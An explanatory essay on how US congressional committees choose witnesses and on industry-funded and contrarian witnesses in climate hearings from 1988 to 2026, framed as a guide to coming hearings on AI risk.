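# Industry-funded and contrarian witnesses in congressional climate hearings, and what they predict for hearings on AI risk

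## How a congressional committee chooses its witnesses

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House of Representatives or the Senate takes testimony, usually in public. Committees have held hearings on climate change for several decades. From the 1990s onward, they often heard from scientists who stated the mainstream view, that the planet is warming and human activity is the main cause, alongside a few contrarian witnesses, who disputed that warming was real, mainly human-caused or serious enough to act on. Some of the contrarians, but not all, were also industry-funded, meaning they had taken pay or research money from companies or trade groups with a stake in the outcome.

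People still disagree about what the pairing did. Some say industry used these witnesses to make settled findings look unsettled and so delay regulation. The contrarians say they gave Congress honest dissent that it needed to hear. Others say party politics and the cost of climate bills decided the outcome, regardless of the testimony. The disagreement matters again because committees now hear testimony on artificial intelligence, both from researchers who warn of catastrophe and from others who think that risk is negligible or too speculative to legislate on.

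Who testifies depends mostly on which party controls the committee.

### What a hearing is for

*Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Carr, 2006) describes hearings as the main formal way committees collect and analyse information early in policymaking. It sorts them into legislative hearings on bills or possible bills, oversight hearings on how the executive branch is doing its work, and investigative hearings into suspected wrongdoing. One hearing can be of more than one type. The Senate also holds confirmation hearings on the president's nominees.

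The official purpose of a hearing is to gather information. The question period also lets a committee build a public record to support later action, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. A sponsor can cite that record when a bill reaches the floor.

Members also prepare for the camera, and House hearings have had to be webcast where practicable since 2011. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Rules Committee training sheet for members, advises them to know the answers they want before they ask, to find out what the chair hopes to get on the record, and to ask friendly witnesses which questions they would like. It also recommends setting witnesses against one another by reading one witness's claim aloud and inviting another to respond, because the resulting debate often makes good testimony.

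These purposes call for different panels. A chair who wants to learn has reason to invite the best-informed people. A chair who wants a record for a bill will prefer people who support it, and one who wants attention may prefer witnesses likely to start a fight. The rules do not require a chair to say which purpose a hearing serves.

### Who picks the panel

The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, sets the hearing's subject and date and must normally announce them a week ahead. The majority also invites most of the witnesses, who are called majority witnesses. The other party chooses the rest, who are called minority witnesses.

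In the House, the minority members of a committee may call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask before it ends. This was only a custom until the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 made it a right. Members rarely invoke the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Because both sides know that the minority could demand an extra day, the majority usually agrees to invite a minority witness or two to the original day.

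Even when the minority insists on calling its own witnesses, the majority keeps much of the control over the hearing. The chair picks the day and place, decides whether the minority's witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and can schedule another day for more majority witnesses. The committee, and therefore its majority, also judges what testimony is pertinent.

The joint committee of Congress that proposed the rule in the 1960s justified it by saying that hearings normally include witnesses for "both sides of the issue". The assumption that an issue has two sides, each backed by a party, fits a dispute over a tax better than a question about the temperature record.

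No House-wide rule fixes the ratio of majority to minority witnesses. The House Rules Committee said in 2011 that some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others gave it one witness per panel. Under the second practice, a panel of four has three majority witnesses and one minority witness.

The Senate gives committee minorities a similar right to call witnesses for a day, and committees also make their own arrangements. The Finance Committee goes further than most. It directs staff to seek a balance of views early in the hearings and lets every member choose witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

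### One witness list

On 17 September 2025 a House subcommittee on technology held a hearing on the future of AI. Six Republicans and four Democrats sat on the subcommittee, and Nancy Mace, a Republican, chaired it. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), lists three witnesses:

- Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group
- Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group
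- Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, with the words "Minority Witness" in brackets after her name

The other two names have no label. The two-to-one split matches a one-third allotment on a panel of three.

The hearing followed the usual order. All three witnesses had filed written statements, which members received beforehand. The witnesses took an oath, and Mace asked each to speak for no more than five minutes. After the opening statements in a House hearing, each member has five minutes to question the witnesses, usually alternating between the parties. A scientist may therefore have five minutes to cover an entire field, and then only the time each member leaves for answers.

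The label "majority witness" means only that the majority invited the witness, not that the witness plays down the risk. The two majority witnesses at this hearing had quite different messages. Fabrizio, speaking for more than 1,200 companies, asked for a ten-year pause in the enforcement of state and local AI laws. Hammond warned that AI systems able to speed up AI research were coming sooner than many people realised, and he wanted the government to monitor the most advanced ones as a matter of national security.

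### The arithmetic of three to one

Suppose that 95% of specialists accept a finding and 5% dispute it, but the two parties disagree about it and each invites witnesses who share its view. If the majority party chooses three of the four witnesses, 75% of the panel will dispute the finding when the doubting party controls the committee. If an election then gives the other party control, that share will fall to 25%, even though the share of specialists who dispute the finding is still 5%.

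If a committee picked four specialists at random from the same pool, the panel would include no doubters about 81% of the time, and three or more about once in 2,000 draws. The panel would need twenty seats for one doubter to match their share of the pool.

Even a panel of three mainstream witnesses and one dissenter gives dissent five times its share in this example. A panel of one against one gives it ten times its share and is the plainest case of false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. Inviting a dissenter can still be reasonable, because a committee may well learn more from one able critic than from a fourth witness who agrees with the other three. But viewers can't judge the state of a science from the balance of witnesses, because that balance reflects the result of the last election.

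In the 115th Congress (2017–18), when Republicans ran the House, its Science Committee repeatedly held lopsided climate hearings in which three of the four witnesses disputed the consensus, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *How the Abuse of Congressional Oversight Powers Harms Science*. The Fund, which advocates for scientists and gives them free legal help, based this claim on press coverage of particular hearings, so it shows that such panels happened more than once but not how common they were. After Democrats took over the House in 2019, contrarian groups still appeared, but as minority witnesses.

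Party control also shapes the panel in less visible ways. Democratic staff of the House Natural Resources Committee reviewed the 310 witnesses from outside the federal government who testified before that committee in the same Congress, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund. Nearly a third spoke for industry. Energy developers were the largest industry group, and more than two-thirds of them represented coal, oil or gas, while renewable energy developers had one witness. Of the experts on natural resources, 62% came from think tanks and 38% from universities. The staff worked for the minority party, which had a strong motive to publish such a count, and the count covers only one committee over two years. Still, a committee that relies this heavily on industry and think tanks will hear a narrower range of views than the number of witnesses suggests.

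### Truth in Testimony

Members can discount a witness's testimony if they know who pays the witness. A House rule is meant to help with this, but its designers had a different kind of payment in mind.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reviewed 3,400 people who testified to 15 House and Senate committees in 1995. Well over half depended on the federal government for a grant, a contract or a salary. Heritage complained that witnesses were using hearings to ask for more of the federal money they already lived on. Its *Truth in Testimony* offered draft wording for a rule that would require witnesses to declare their federal grants and contracts, but not private funding, and would keep testimony without the declaration out of the hearing record.

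The House adopted a rule along these lines in January 1997, on the first day of the 105th Congress. Its sponsor was John Doolittle, a California Republican, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony*. The notes in the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* describe the later changes. In 2011 the House required committees to put the declarations online. In 2015 it required witnesses to declare contracts and payments from foreign governments too, but limited the whole requirement to money related to the hearing's subject.

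The House made its largest revision in January 2021, when it lengthened the period the forms cover to 36 months, added foreign grants, and told committees to publish the forms 24 hours before the witness appears, where practicable. It also began requiring witnesses to declare whether they are a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject. Sludge (2021), a news site that covers money in politics, used Robert Work as an example of the gap in the earlier rules. He had identified himself to a committee as a former deputy secretary of defense, but he also sat on the board of Raytheon, which held Defense Department contracts related to AI. No form was online, so the public could not tell whether he had disclosed his board seat.

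In 2025, House rules required a nongovernmental witness to file a curriculum vitae and disclose the amount and source of any relevant federal or foreign-government money, along with any relevant fiduciary position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). The witness also had to disclose such money if it went to an organisation the witness represented.

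Witnesses do not have to disclose research money from private companies. Suppose two climate scientists testify at the same hearing. One funds her laboratory with grants from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and must list each relevant grant and its amount. The other has a grant from a coal company and no government money, so he can truthfully leave that part of the form blank. Since 2021, he would also have had to disclose a seat on the company's board. A member who compared the two forms would conclude that the first scientist had the financial interest. A resolution introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in the 117th Congress (2021–22) proposed wider disclosure but, like the existing rules, dealt with federal and foreign money.

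Heritage's witnesses testified to the Natural Resources Committee more often than those of any other organisation in 2017 and 2018, according to the committee's staff. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund notes that foundations linked to Koch Industries, a company with large oil interests, have given Heritage money, but the rule that Heritage had drafted did not cover those gifts.

Compliance has been poor even where the rule applies. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined the forms of nongovernmental witnesses who appeared before three House committees from 2016 to 2018. About 10% of those at Foreign Affairs and about 26% at Appropriations had filed no form. No form was public for about 77% of the witnesses at Armed Services, though that committee said it had received some that it never posted. POGO also found that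 think-tank scholars did not have to declare their think tank's funding if their invitations asked them to testify as individuals, even though members introduced them by their think-tank titles. In 2011 the only penalty for noncompliance was leaving the testimony out of the printed record, and POGO found none beyond the chance that a member might complain on the House floor.

In the years POGO studied, the Senate had no equivalent chamber-wide rule requiring witnesses to declare any funding. Its committees ask for written testimony, usually 24 to 72 hours before the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

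Congress's forms are therefore a poor way to learn who paid a contrarian witness. In 2015, after a newspaper reported one such witness's links to the fossil fuel industry, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee asked seven universities for the funding details of researchers who had testified. He also asked for the researchers' correspondence, but withdrew that request after an outcry over academic freedom.

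### What climate science had concluded by 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007

A fair assessment compares testimony with what scientists knew when it was given. The usual benchmark is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research every several years. In 1990 the panel was certain that emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. It did not yet attribute the warming already observed to human activity, because natural variation could still explain it, and it did not expect unequivocal detection for a decade or more. It put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, at 1.5 to 4.5°C. By 1995 it judged that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2001 it found it likely, meaning a chance of at least two in three, that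 greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2007 it called the warming itself unequivocal, raised its confidence in the human cause to more than 90%, and raised the bottom of its sensitivity range to 2°C. A witness who told Congress that nobody had yet proved a human cause would therefore have agreed with the panel in 1991 but contradicted it in 2008.

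## Climate hearings from 1988 to 2026: who was paired with whom

James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 23 June 1988. He said in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988) that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, and that the warming was now large enough to link to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". This went further than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was ready to go in its first assessment in 1990. Hansen put the chance that he was wrong at 1%, according to a wire report in the Press Herald. He did not blame that summer's drought and heat wave on the greenhouse effect, but he expected more like them, according to the version of the report that the Associated Press (2018) republished.

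Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, organised the hearing and later said he had timed it for a spell of very high temperatures in Washington, according to the encyclopedia entry *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*. Another witness, Michael Oppenheimer, introduced himself as an atmospheric physicist and senior scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group (*Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer*, 1988).

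Before Hansen testified, scientists had discussed climate change mainly in their journals, according to *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008), from the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. The record therefore starts with his testimony, though he was well ahead of the consensus that humans were causing the warming.

### Rohrabacher's hearing on climate models, 1995

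Republicans took control of the House in January 1995, and Dana Rohrabacher of California became chair of the Science Committee's subcommittee on energy and environment. He had called the theory of global warming "liberal clap trap" at worst, according to the American Institute of Physics. He began a series of hearings on whether federal agencies had let politics distort their science, and said he wanted to "hear from both sides equally". The first, in September, covered the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The second, on 16 November 1995, covered climate models, which were labelled "case study 2" in the hearing's official title (House Committee on Science, *Scientific integrity and public trust*, 1996).

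Rohrabacher asked whether anyone was certain enough about warming to justify changing millions of lives at great cost. Seven witnesses answered on two panels. AIP's *Rohrabacher Challenges Implications of Global Warming* (1995) describes the testimony of six:

- Peter Guerrero of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, said that clouds and limited computing power made the models less accurate but did not make climate change less likely.
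- Jerry Mahlman of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) called the problem "very real" and said that how to respond was a value judgement beyond science.
- Robert Watson of the White House science office said that the models simulated the combined effect of greenhouse gases and cooling aerosols quite well.
- Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia doubted the models.
- William Nierenberg of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography had no doubt that carbon dioxide would influence the climate, but thought it safe to wait before acting.
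- Thomas Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, argued that past warm periods had been good for people and that this one would be too.

Michaels was a climatologist who later worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1995 he argued about the size of the warming. He said that Congress could not trust reports of grave ecological consequences, because estimates of future warming had fallen and the models still left out some important factors. He also said that the models and the data were converging. He was still testifying as a contrarian fifteen years later.

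None of the seven denied that the climate would change. The six split roughly three to three, though not cleanly, on how much it would matter and how soon to act. Nierenberg thought waiting was safe because, by newer calculations, carbon dioxide stayed in the air for less time, so a later cut in emissions would work faster. Later in the hearing he agreed that society should curb emissions in the short term "even if it costs a little bit". Moore conceded to Lynn Rivers, a Michigan Democrat, that he could not be sure warming from carbon dioxide would have the same results as earlier warm periods. He added that carbon dioxide levels had been higher millions of years ago, and she pointed out that there were no people then.

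Rohrabacher said at the end of the hearing that he was more sceptical than before it, even though a federal auditor, a NOAA scientist and a White House official on the balanced panel had all said that the risk was real.

George Brown, a California Democrat and the committee's senior minority member, answered with a staff report on the whole series, which also included a hearing on dioxin. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Brown Releases Report on Fringe Science* (1996) summarises it. Brown's staff found no credible evidence for the misconduct charges that witnesses had made against government researchers. They also objected to the majority's idea of "sound science", which required empirical proof of harm before any regulation. Under that standard, a committee could not use computer models and could act only after the damage had happened. They accused the majority of assuming that truth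 was more likely at the fringes of science than in the mainstream, and of treating Congress as a scientific court.

Brown published his criticism two weeks before the 1996 election, and some of the people he criticised objected to the word "fringe". One dioxin witness replied in an article for the Cato Institute that his testimony had quoted or paraphrased the official science board that reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) work. The word doesn't suit the climate panel very well either, since every witness on it expected the climate to change. Brown's objection to the standard of proof holds with or without that label, because nobody can observe the climate of 2050 in advance.

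### A novelist, a disputed graph and one dissenter per panel

On 28 September 2005, James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, chaired a hearing of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works titled *The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making*. His witnesses included the thriller writer Michael Crichton and the hurricane forecaster William Gray. David Sandalow of the Brookings Institution also testified.

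RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, listed familiar claims made by Crichton, Gray and Inhofe and rejected all of them. They included the claims that scientists in the 1970s had proclaimed an imminent ice age and that climate must be unpredictable because weather is chaotic. The list does not show whether the novelist, the forecaster or the chairman made each claim. RealClimate's contributors also had a stake in the dispute, since Michael Mann, one of its founders, was by then the contrarians' favourite target.

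Mann had helped produce the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, reconstructed from tree rings and other indirect evidence. The curve slopes gently downward until about 1900 and then turns sharply up. The graph appeared prominently in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2001 report, and critics said Mann had hidden its uncertainty. In the mid-2000s, the dispute did not yet divide neatly by party. Mann later told Congress that Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, had attacked him over the graph at that time, but that two other Republicans, Senator John McCain and Sherwood Boehlert, who then chaired the House Science Committee, had supported him.

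The mix of witnesses changed when Democrats ran the House from 2007 to 2010. In November 2010 Brian Baird, who chaired the House Science Committee's energy and environment subcommittee, held a four-hour hearing with three panels. According to Climate Science Watch, an advocacy project, the Republican minority chose one witness for each panel: Richard Lindzen, Michaels and Judith Curry. The other witnesses included a NOAA marine scientist, the head of the Navy's climate task force and an adviser from the housing department.

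Lindzen was a professor of atmospheric sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and few contrarian witnesses had stronger academic credentials. He accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate sensitivity is much lower than the models indicate and that warming will therefore be modest. Seitz, Lindzen and colleagues' *Carbon Dioxide Science Panel* (1995) records that he and Michaels had already appeared together outside Congress, on an expert panel that coal interests co-sponsored in a Minnesota utility case.

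### The House Science Committee, 31 March 2011

Republicans won the House in November 2010, and Ralph Hall of Texas took over the Science Committee. The EPA had issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, a formal determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which obliged the agency to regulate them. A month earlier someone had leaked thousands of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in Britain. Hall thought the emails showed a corrupt process, and he wanted to know whether the finding rested on it. The transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Climate Change* (2012), lists six witnesses:

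- J. Scott Armstrong, professor of marketing at the Wharton School
- Richard Muller, professor of physics at the University of California, Berkeley
- John Christy, who directed the Earth System Science Center at the University of Alabama in Huntsville
- Peter Glaser, an energy and environmental lawyer
- Kerry Emanuel, professor of atmospheric science at MIT
- David Montgomery, an economist

Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the senior Democrat, said Republicans had complained for years that Democrats ignored a large body of dissenting climate scientists. Now that Republicans could invite those scientists to testify, she asked, "where are they?" She counted three scientists on the panel, none of whom denied that humans were affecting the climate.

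**Christy** came closest to what Hall had promised. He was Alabama's state climatologist, had won awards for the satellite temperature records he built with Roy Spencer, and had been a lead author of the 2001 report that included the hockey stick graph. He agreed that extra greenhouse gases have a warming influence, but disputed how large the effect is and how official assessments describe it.

At this hearing Christy mostly attacked the assessment process. Lead authors have the final say over their chapters, so they judge their own work against that of their critics, which he called a conflict of interest. His first example was the hockey stick, whose author also wrote the section that presented it. Another tree-ring series showed cooling after 1960, when thermometers showed warming, and the published figure left that part out. Christy drew the obvious inference that tree rings might have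 missed earlier warm periods too. He wanted Congress to commission a second opinion from climate scientists, overseen by a "non-activist team" of people such as physicists, engineers and attorneys.

Emanuel had served on one of the British panels that investigated the emails. He agreed that a few scientists had shown poor judgement in drawing one such graph, but said that they had left out data they knew to be false and that the full series was in the published literature. His panel found no intent to deceive. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, pressed him on whether the panel had held public hearings, interviewed critics or released recordings of its interviews. Emanuel conceded that he did not believe it had released recordings.

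**Muller** gave the most surprising testimony of the day. He had long doubted the surface temperature records, according to AIP's *House Science Hearing Showcases Partisan Climate Debate* (2011), and had founded the Berkeley Earth project to check them. The existing research groups used between 12% and 22% of roughly 39,000 weather stations, and sceptics suspected them of favouring stations with large temperature increases. So Muller's team recalculated the trend from a random sample of about 2% of the stations, or roughly 780. They found that land temperatures had risen by about 0.7°C since 1957, very close to the earlier results.

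He also tested a complaint by Anthony Watts, a blogger whose volunteers had shown that many American stations stood in car parks or near other sources of heat. A badly placed thermometer may read too high, but an error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the trend. Muller found that over fifty years the good stations had warmed by 0.009°C per decade more than the poor ones, a difference he considered consistent with zero.

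The chair may have chosen Muller for his known doubts, but Muller had since tested them. He told the committee that these results were preliminary, that his team had not yet corrected for several known biases, and that no journal had published them. He praised Watts for doing important work, and proposed an agency to fund research quickly whether or not it challenged current understanding. His written statement listed the project's donors, including the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, which gave $150,000, about a quarter of the total.

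Armstrong said that the best forecast was no long-term warming. He had checked the IPCC's 2007 report against his own list of forecasting principles and judged that it violated 72 of the 89 that applied. He had also tested a forecast of no change against the IPCC's projected warming rate over the years from 1850 to 2007. The errors from the IPCC's rate were 7.7 times as large on average, and 12.6 times as large for forecasts 91 to 100 years ahead. But a 91-year forecast that ends by 2007 has to start by 1916, before most of the rise in carbon dioxide. His test mainly showed that a warming rate projected for a century of heavy emissions fits poorly when applied to a period that began with low emissions.

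The other two did not dispute the climate science directly. Glaser argued that the EPA had rushed its finding, allowing only 60 days for public comment, and had reached its decision before seeking comment. Montgomery said he had not come to question climate science, and argued that American cuts would cost a great deal and achieve little unless China and India joined in. He said that, according to the EPA's own modelling, one earlier climate bill would have lowered the concentration of greenhouse gases by 12 parts per million, against a target of 550.

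Emanuel presented the mainstream view that physicists had worked out the greenhouse effect more than a century earlier and that the recent warming was very likely due mostly to greenhouse gases. He acknowledged that projections ranged from benign to catastrophic, and said this was a reason to act, much as people insure a house without expecting it to burn down. He said that every field has mavericks and science needs them, but that politicians who turn them into "mascots" are engaging in advocacy.

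The questions were rougher. Brad Miller, a North Carolina Democrat, tried to enter into the record a paper from Armstrong's website on predicting elections from politicians' faces. Miller said it had pointed to an easy win for Hillary Clinton in the race for the 2008 nomination. He also asked Glaser whether his personal opinions differed from his clients'. Donna Edwards, a Maryland Democrat, asked all six witnesses about money from energy companies, and Muller and Glaser said they had taken some.

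The panel was lopsided on policy. Four of the six witnesses argued against the EPA's finding or against costly American cuts, and only Emanuel made a sustained case for acting on the risk, though Muller thought that high-end warming would call for very rapid action. The witnesses were closer on the science, so it would be wrong to count the panel as five against one. When Johnson asked the three physical scientists whether greenhouse gases were at least partly to blame for warming, all three accepted a warming influence, though Christy would not say that temperatures would keep rising. Only Armstrong forecast no warming.

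### The House Science Committee, 29 March 2017

Six years later, Lamar Smith, another Texas Republican, chaired a hearing of the same committee. The day before the hearing, President Trump had ordered the EPA to revisit the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on power plant emissions. Smith said he believed that humans played a role in climate change but that significant questions remained about how much. The majority invited Christy, Curry and Roger Pielke Jr., and Mann was the fourth witness. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Climate Science* (2017), Johnson noted that the three majority witnesses had appeared before Congress at least 20 times between them in the previous decade.

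Curry had recently resigned a tenured post at the Georgia Institute of Technology. She told the committee that she had supported the consensus until the leaked emails persuaded her that she had fallen into groupthink. She then reviewed the evidence herself and decided that the panel's confidence was too high. In her written testimony, excerpted in Climate Feedback's *House Science Hearing on Climate Science*, she accepted that the climate has warmed for at least a century but wrote that "we do not know how much humans have contributed".

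Christy had moved from arguing about process to arguing about data. He averaged the output of 32 groups of climate models for the tropical atmosphere over 38 years and compared it with measurements from balloons, satellites and the merged records that weather forecasters use. The simulated air warmed much faster than the real air. He concluded that the models failed to describe the atmosphere, and added that a statistical model could largely reproduce the observed trends without extra greenhouse gases. Models that warm the tropical air too quickly may overstate climate sensitivity, but the mismatch does not show that the observed warming was natural.

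Mann said that at least 97% of publishing climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, yet he made up only 25% of the panel. He described the other three witnesses as people who "reject this consensus or downplay its significance". He also said that Berkeley Earth, Muller's project, had confirmed a NOAA temperature study that Smith had attacked.

Mann's count depends heavily on the second half of that phrase. Pielke, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, accepts that humans are warming the planet. He argued that there was little scientific basis for saying that greenhouse gases had already made hurricanes, floods, droughts and tornadoes more frequent or intense, or had increased the economic damage from them, and he cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in support. Mann had just told the committee that climate change was making some droughts and floods more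 likely, so the two disagreed on an important point. But they agreed on the cause of global warming, and on that question the panel had two contrarians, not three. Counting every majority witness as a contrarian will therefore overstate the number of contrarians.

All three majority witnesses were among the professors whose funding the senior Democrat on the Natural Resources Committee had asked about in 2015. Pielke said his university had investigated and found no fossil fuel money, but the episode had badly damaged his ability to work on climate. He thought hearings were good at showing partisan differences over policy but poor at describing the state of a science. He said Congress should leave the description of the science to formal assessments and make sure those included people with minority views.

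### From the witness table to a government report

In 2025 Christy and Curry got something close to the second opinion Christy had asked for in 2011. The Department of Energy appointed them to a five-member Climate Working Group with Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin, and Ross McKitrick, an economist whose work on temperature records Christy had defended in 2011. The EPA then relied on the group's draft report when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding.

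A federal district court found that the group had violated federal transparency laws, and the group has since disbanded, according to a court motion that Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. The states, cities and environmental groups that filed the motion are suing to save the finding, and they call the group's members "cherry-picked". Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the members are among the top people in the field. The court objected to the group's procedure, not the accuracy of its climate science. Christy's 2011 proposal had also addressed procedure by including overseers who understood the legal rules on evidence and discovery.

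The EPA finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026 and also abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles. By then it had switched to a mainly legal argument, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also argued that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile. The states and groups suing the agency say that it disclaimed the working group's report in the final rule and replaced it with a new analysis of futility. The futility argument is closer to what Montgomery told the Science Committee in 2011 than to anything Christy said. The contrarian scientists' work helped to launch the repeal, but the EPA chose not to use it to defend the final rule.

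Major oil industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, did not fight to overturn the finding, because without it a patchwork of state laws and lawsuits might replace federal rules (Nilsen, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, 2026).

Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set deadlines for preliminary motions only, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). By mid-August it had still not set a schedule for merits briefs, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a guest post, apparently also by Menton, on the blog Anthony Watts founded. Menton accuses the court and the petitioners of stalling. Lawyers expect the case to take years and probably to reach the Supreme Court.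 If the administration wins there, they told Nilsen, only Congress could restore the EPA's authority.

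## The case that industry used witnesses to manufacture doubt

Michaels, Lindzen, Christy and Curry testified before Congress repeatedly over many years. Some scholars accuse industry of deliberately manufacturing doubt about settled science. They think companies with a lot to lose from limits on carbon dioxide helped promote scientists like these four and get them heard. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made a version of this argument in *Merchants of Doubt*, and sociologists have developed it for climate policy. Alternatively, committee chairs may simply have had few dissenters to choose from.

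In *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*, the sociologists Dunlap and McCright argue that opponents of environmental rules learned during the Reagan years that attacking the rules directly could provoke a backlash, so when global warming reached the political agenda, they disputed the problem itself. Fossil fuel companies wanted to protect their profits. Conservatives disliked regulation on principle, and global warming also threatened their vision of endless prosperity through free markets. Dunlap and McCright believe the campaign convinced many policymakers and citizens that the evidence was too uncertain for cutting emissions to be urgent.

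### From a dissenting scientist to a delayed bill

A company or trade group first finds credentialed scientists who doubt the mainstream view, or pays for research likely to raise doubts. A think tank gives these scientists a title, a publisher and a press office. A sympathetic committee chair then invites them to testify, often beside a mainstream scientist. Afterwards, members and reporters can cite the hearing as evidence that scientists disagree, and a member who would rather not vote for a costly bill can call for more research instead. The dissenters didn't have to win the argument, because companies could carry on as before as long as no law limited emissions.

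Other industries had already used parts of this method. The lead industry began a 35-year campaign in 1918 to persuade the public that lead was safe, according to the sociologist Brulle in *Denialism* (2020). In the 1950s the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton defended tobacco by attacking studies that linked smoking to cancer, sponsoring research into other causes of the disease, and publicising the results through scientific front organisations.

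Brulle dates the start of the climate effort to 1989, when the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, issued its first report on the subject. Many of the people in this story had ties to the institute. Nierenberg, from Rohrabacher's 1995 panel, co-founded it, and Lindzen sat on its science advisory board. William O'Keefe, an oil industry executive who fought climate treaties in the 1990s, later became its chief executive.

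The best evidence on think tanks comes from *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap 2003), which studied 14 conservative think tanks between 1990 and 1997, along with five scientists who publicly disputed the seriousness of warming: Michaels, Lindzen, the astrophysicist Sallie Baliunas, the climatologist Robert Balling and Fred Singer, a retired professor of environmental science. All but Balling held a post with at least one think tank. They wrote 20 of the 224 documents on global warming that the think tanks circulated, and 62 of the others cited at least one of the five scientists as an expert. None of the think tanks circulated the scientists' peer-reviewed climate papers. This suggests that the think tanks valued the scientists' credentials more than their research, though it may only mean that congressional staff prefer short policy papers.

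Think-tank fellows testified three times in the five years before Republicans took over Congress and six times in the three years after. McCright and Dunlap also reproduce an exchange from the 1995 hearing on the ozone layer. John Doolittle, the sponsor of the House's disclosure rule, said there was no established consensus about ozone depletion. Lynn Rivers asked which peer-reviewed papers he had consulted. Instead of naming any, he pointed to Singer, who was due to testify later that day, and refused to get into "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents".

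The five sceptics gave only 13 of the 287 testimonies at the 37 main hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. They gave seven from 1990 to 1994, or 1.4 a year, and six from 1995 to 1997, or two a year. McCright and Dunlap also counted every sceptic and every conservative think-tank fellow as a person with strong ties to corporate America, so their figures for that group can't be used to show that the sceptics had such ties.

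In 1997 one think tank also reached Congress outside hearings, by holding a press conference for House members with Balling and another for senators with Baliunas.

### What the strategists wrote down

The case for deliberate deception depends heavily on internal documents. The researcher Geoffrey Supran quotes several in testimony published by the Senate Budget Committee. In 1988–89 Exxon set out to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the enhanced greenhouse effect. A 1989 Exxon memo also advised the company to put more emphasis on costs and political realities.

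In 1991 coal and electricity companies backed a campaign called the Information Council on the Environment, whose strategists wanted to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". How dishonest that was depends on what they meant by global warming. A company could honestly have called the human cause of the observed warming unproven in 1991, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had not yet attributed that warming to human activity, but it could not honestly have called the greenhouse effect unproven. The marketing term "reposition" describes a plan to change what people believed about the science, but it does not show that the strategists planned to use congressional hearings.

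The National Association of Manufacturers founded the **Global Climate Coalition** in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, and two years later it had 79. On average, companies and trade associations from the electricity, coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of its membership, and oil and gas about 15%. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the coalition's history through tax records, testimony, press reports and interviews. The coalition spent about $8.3 million and always used the same three arguments: the science was uncertain, cuts would cost too much, and developing countries had to act too.

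Brulle found that the coalition testified or submitted written statements to Congress 18 times between 1989 and 2001. In the first instance, in July 1989, a DuPont executive argued that the evidence of harm was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated. But the coalition made these statements in its own name, so members who heard them knew that industry was speaking. The speakers Brulle identifies include the president of the National Association of Manufacturers and O'Keefe, who by then led the coalition and had been a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. None of them was one of the five sceptics whom McCright and Dunlap tracked.

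The coalition did use contrarian scientists with the press. In 1992, the day before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change presented a new assessment, the coalition had Michaels and Singer tell reporters that there was essentially no scientific evidence for global warming. It also hired the public relations firm E. Bruce Harrison, whose 1995 plan named key members of Congress as a target. The firm proposed to reach them through business leaders in their districts, local news coverage and an outside economist who would argue for the coalition's position in the media.

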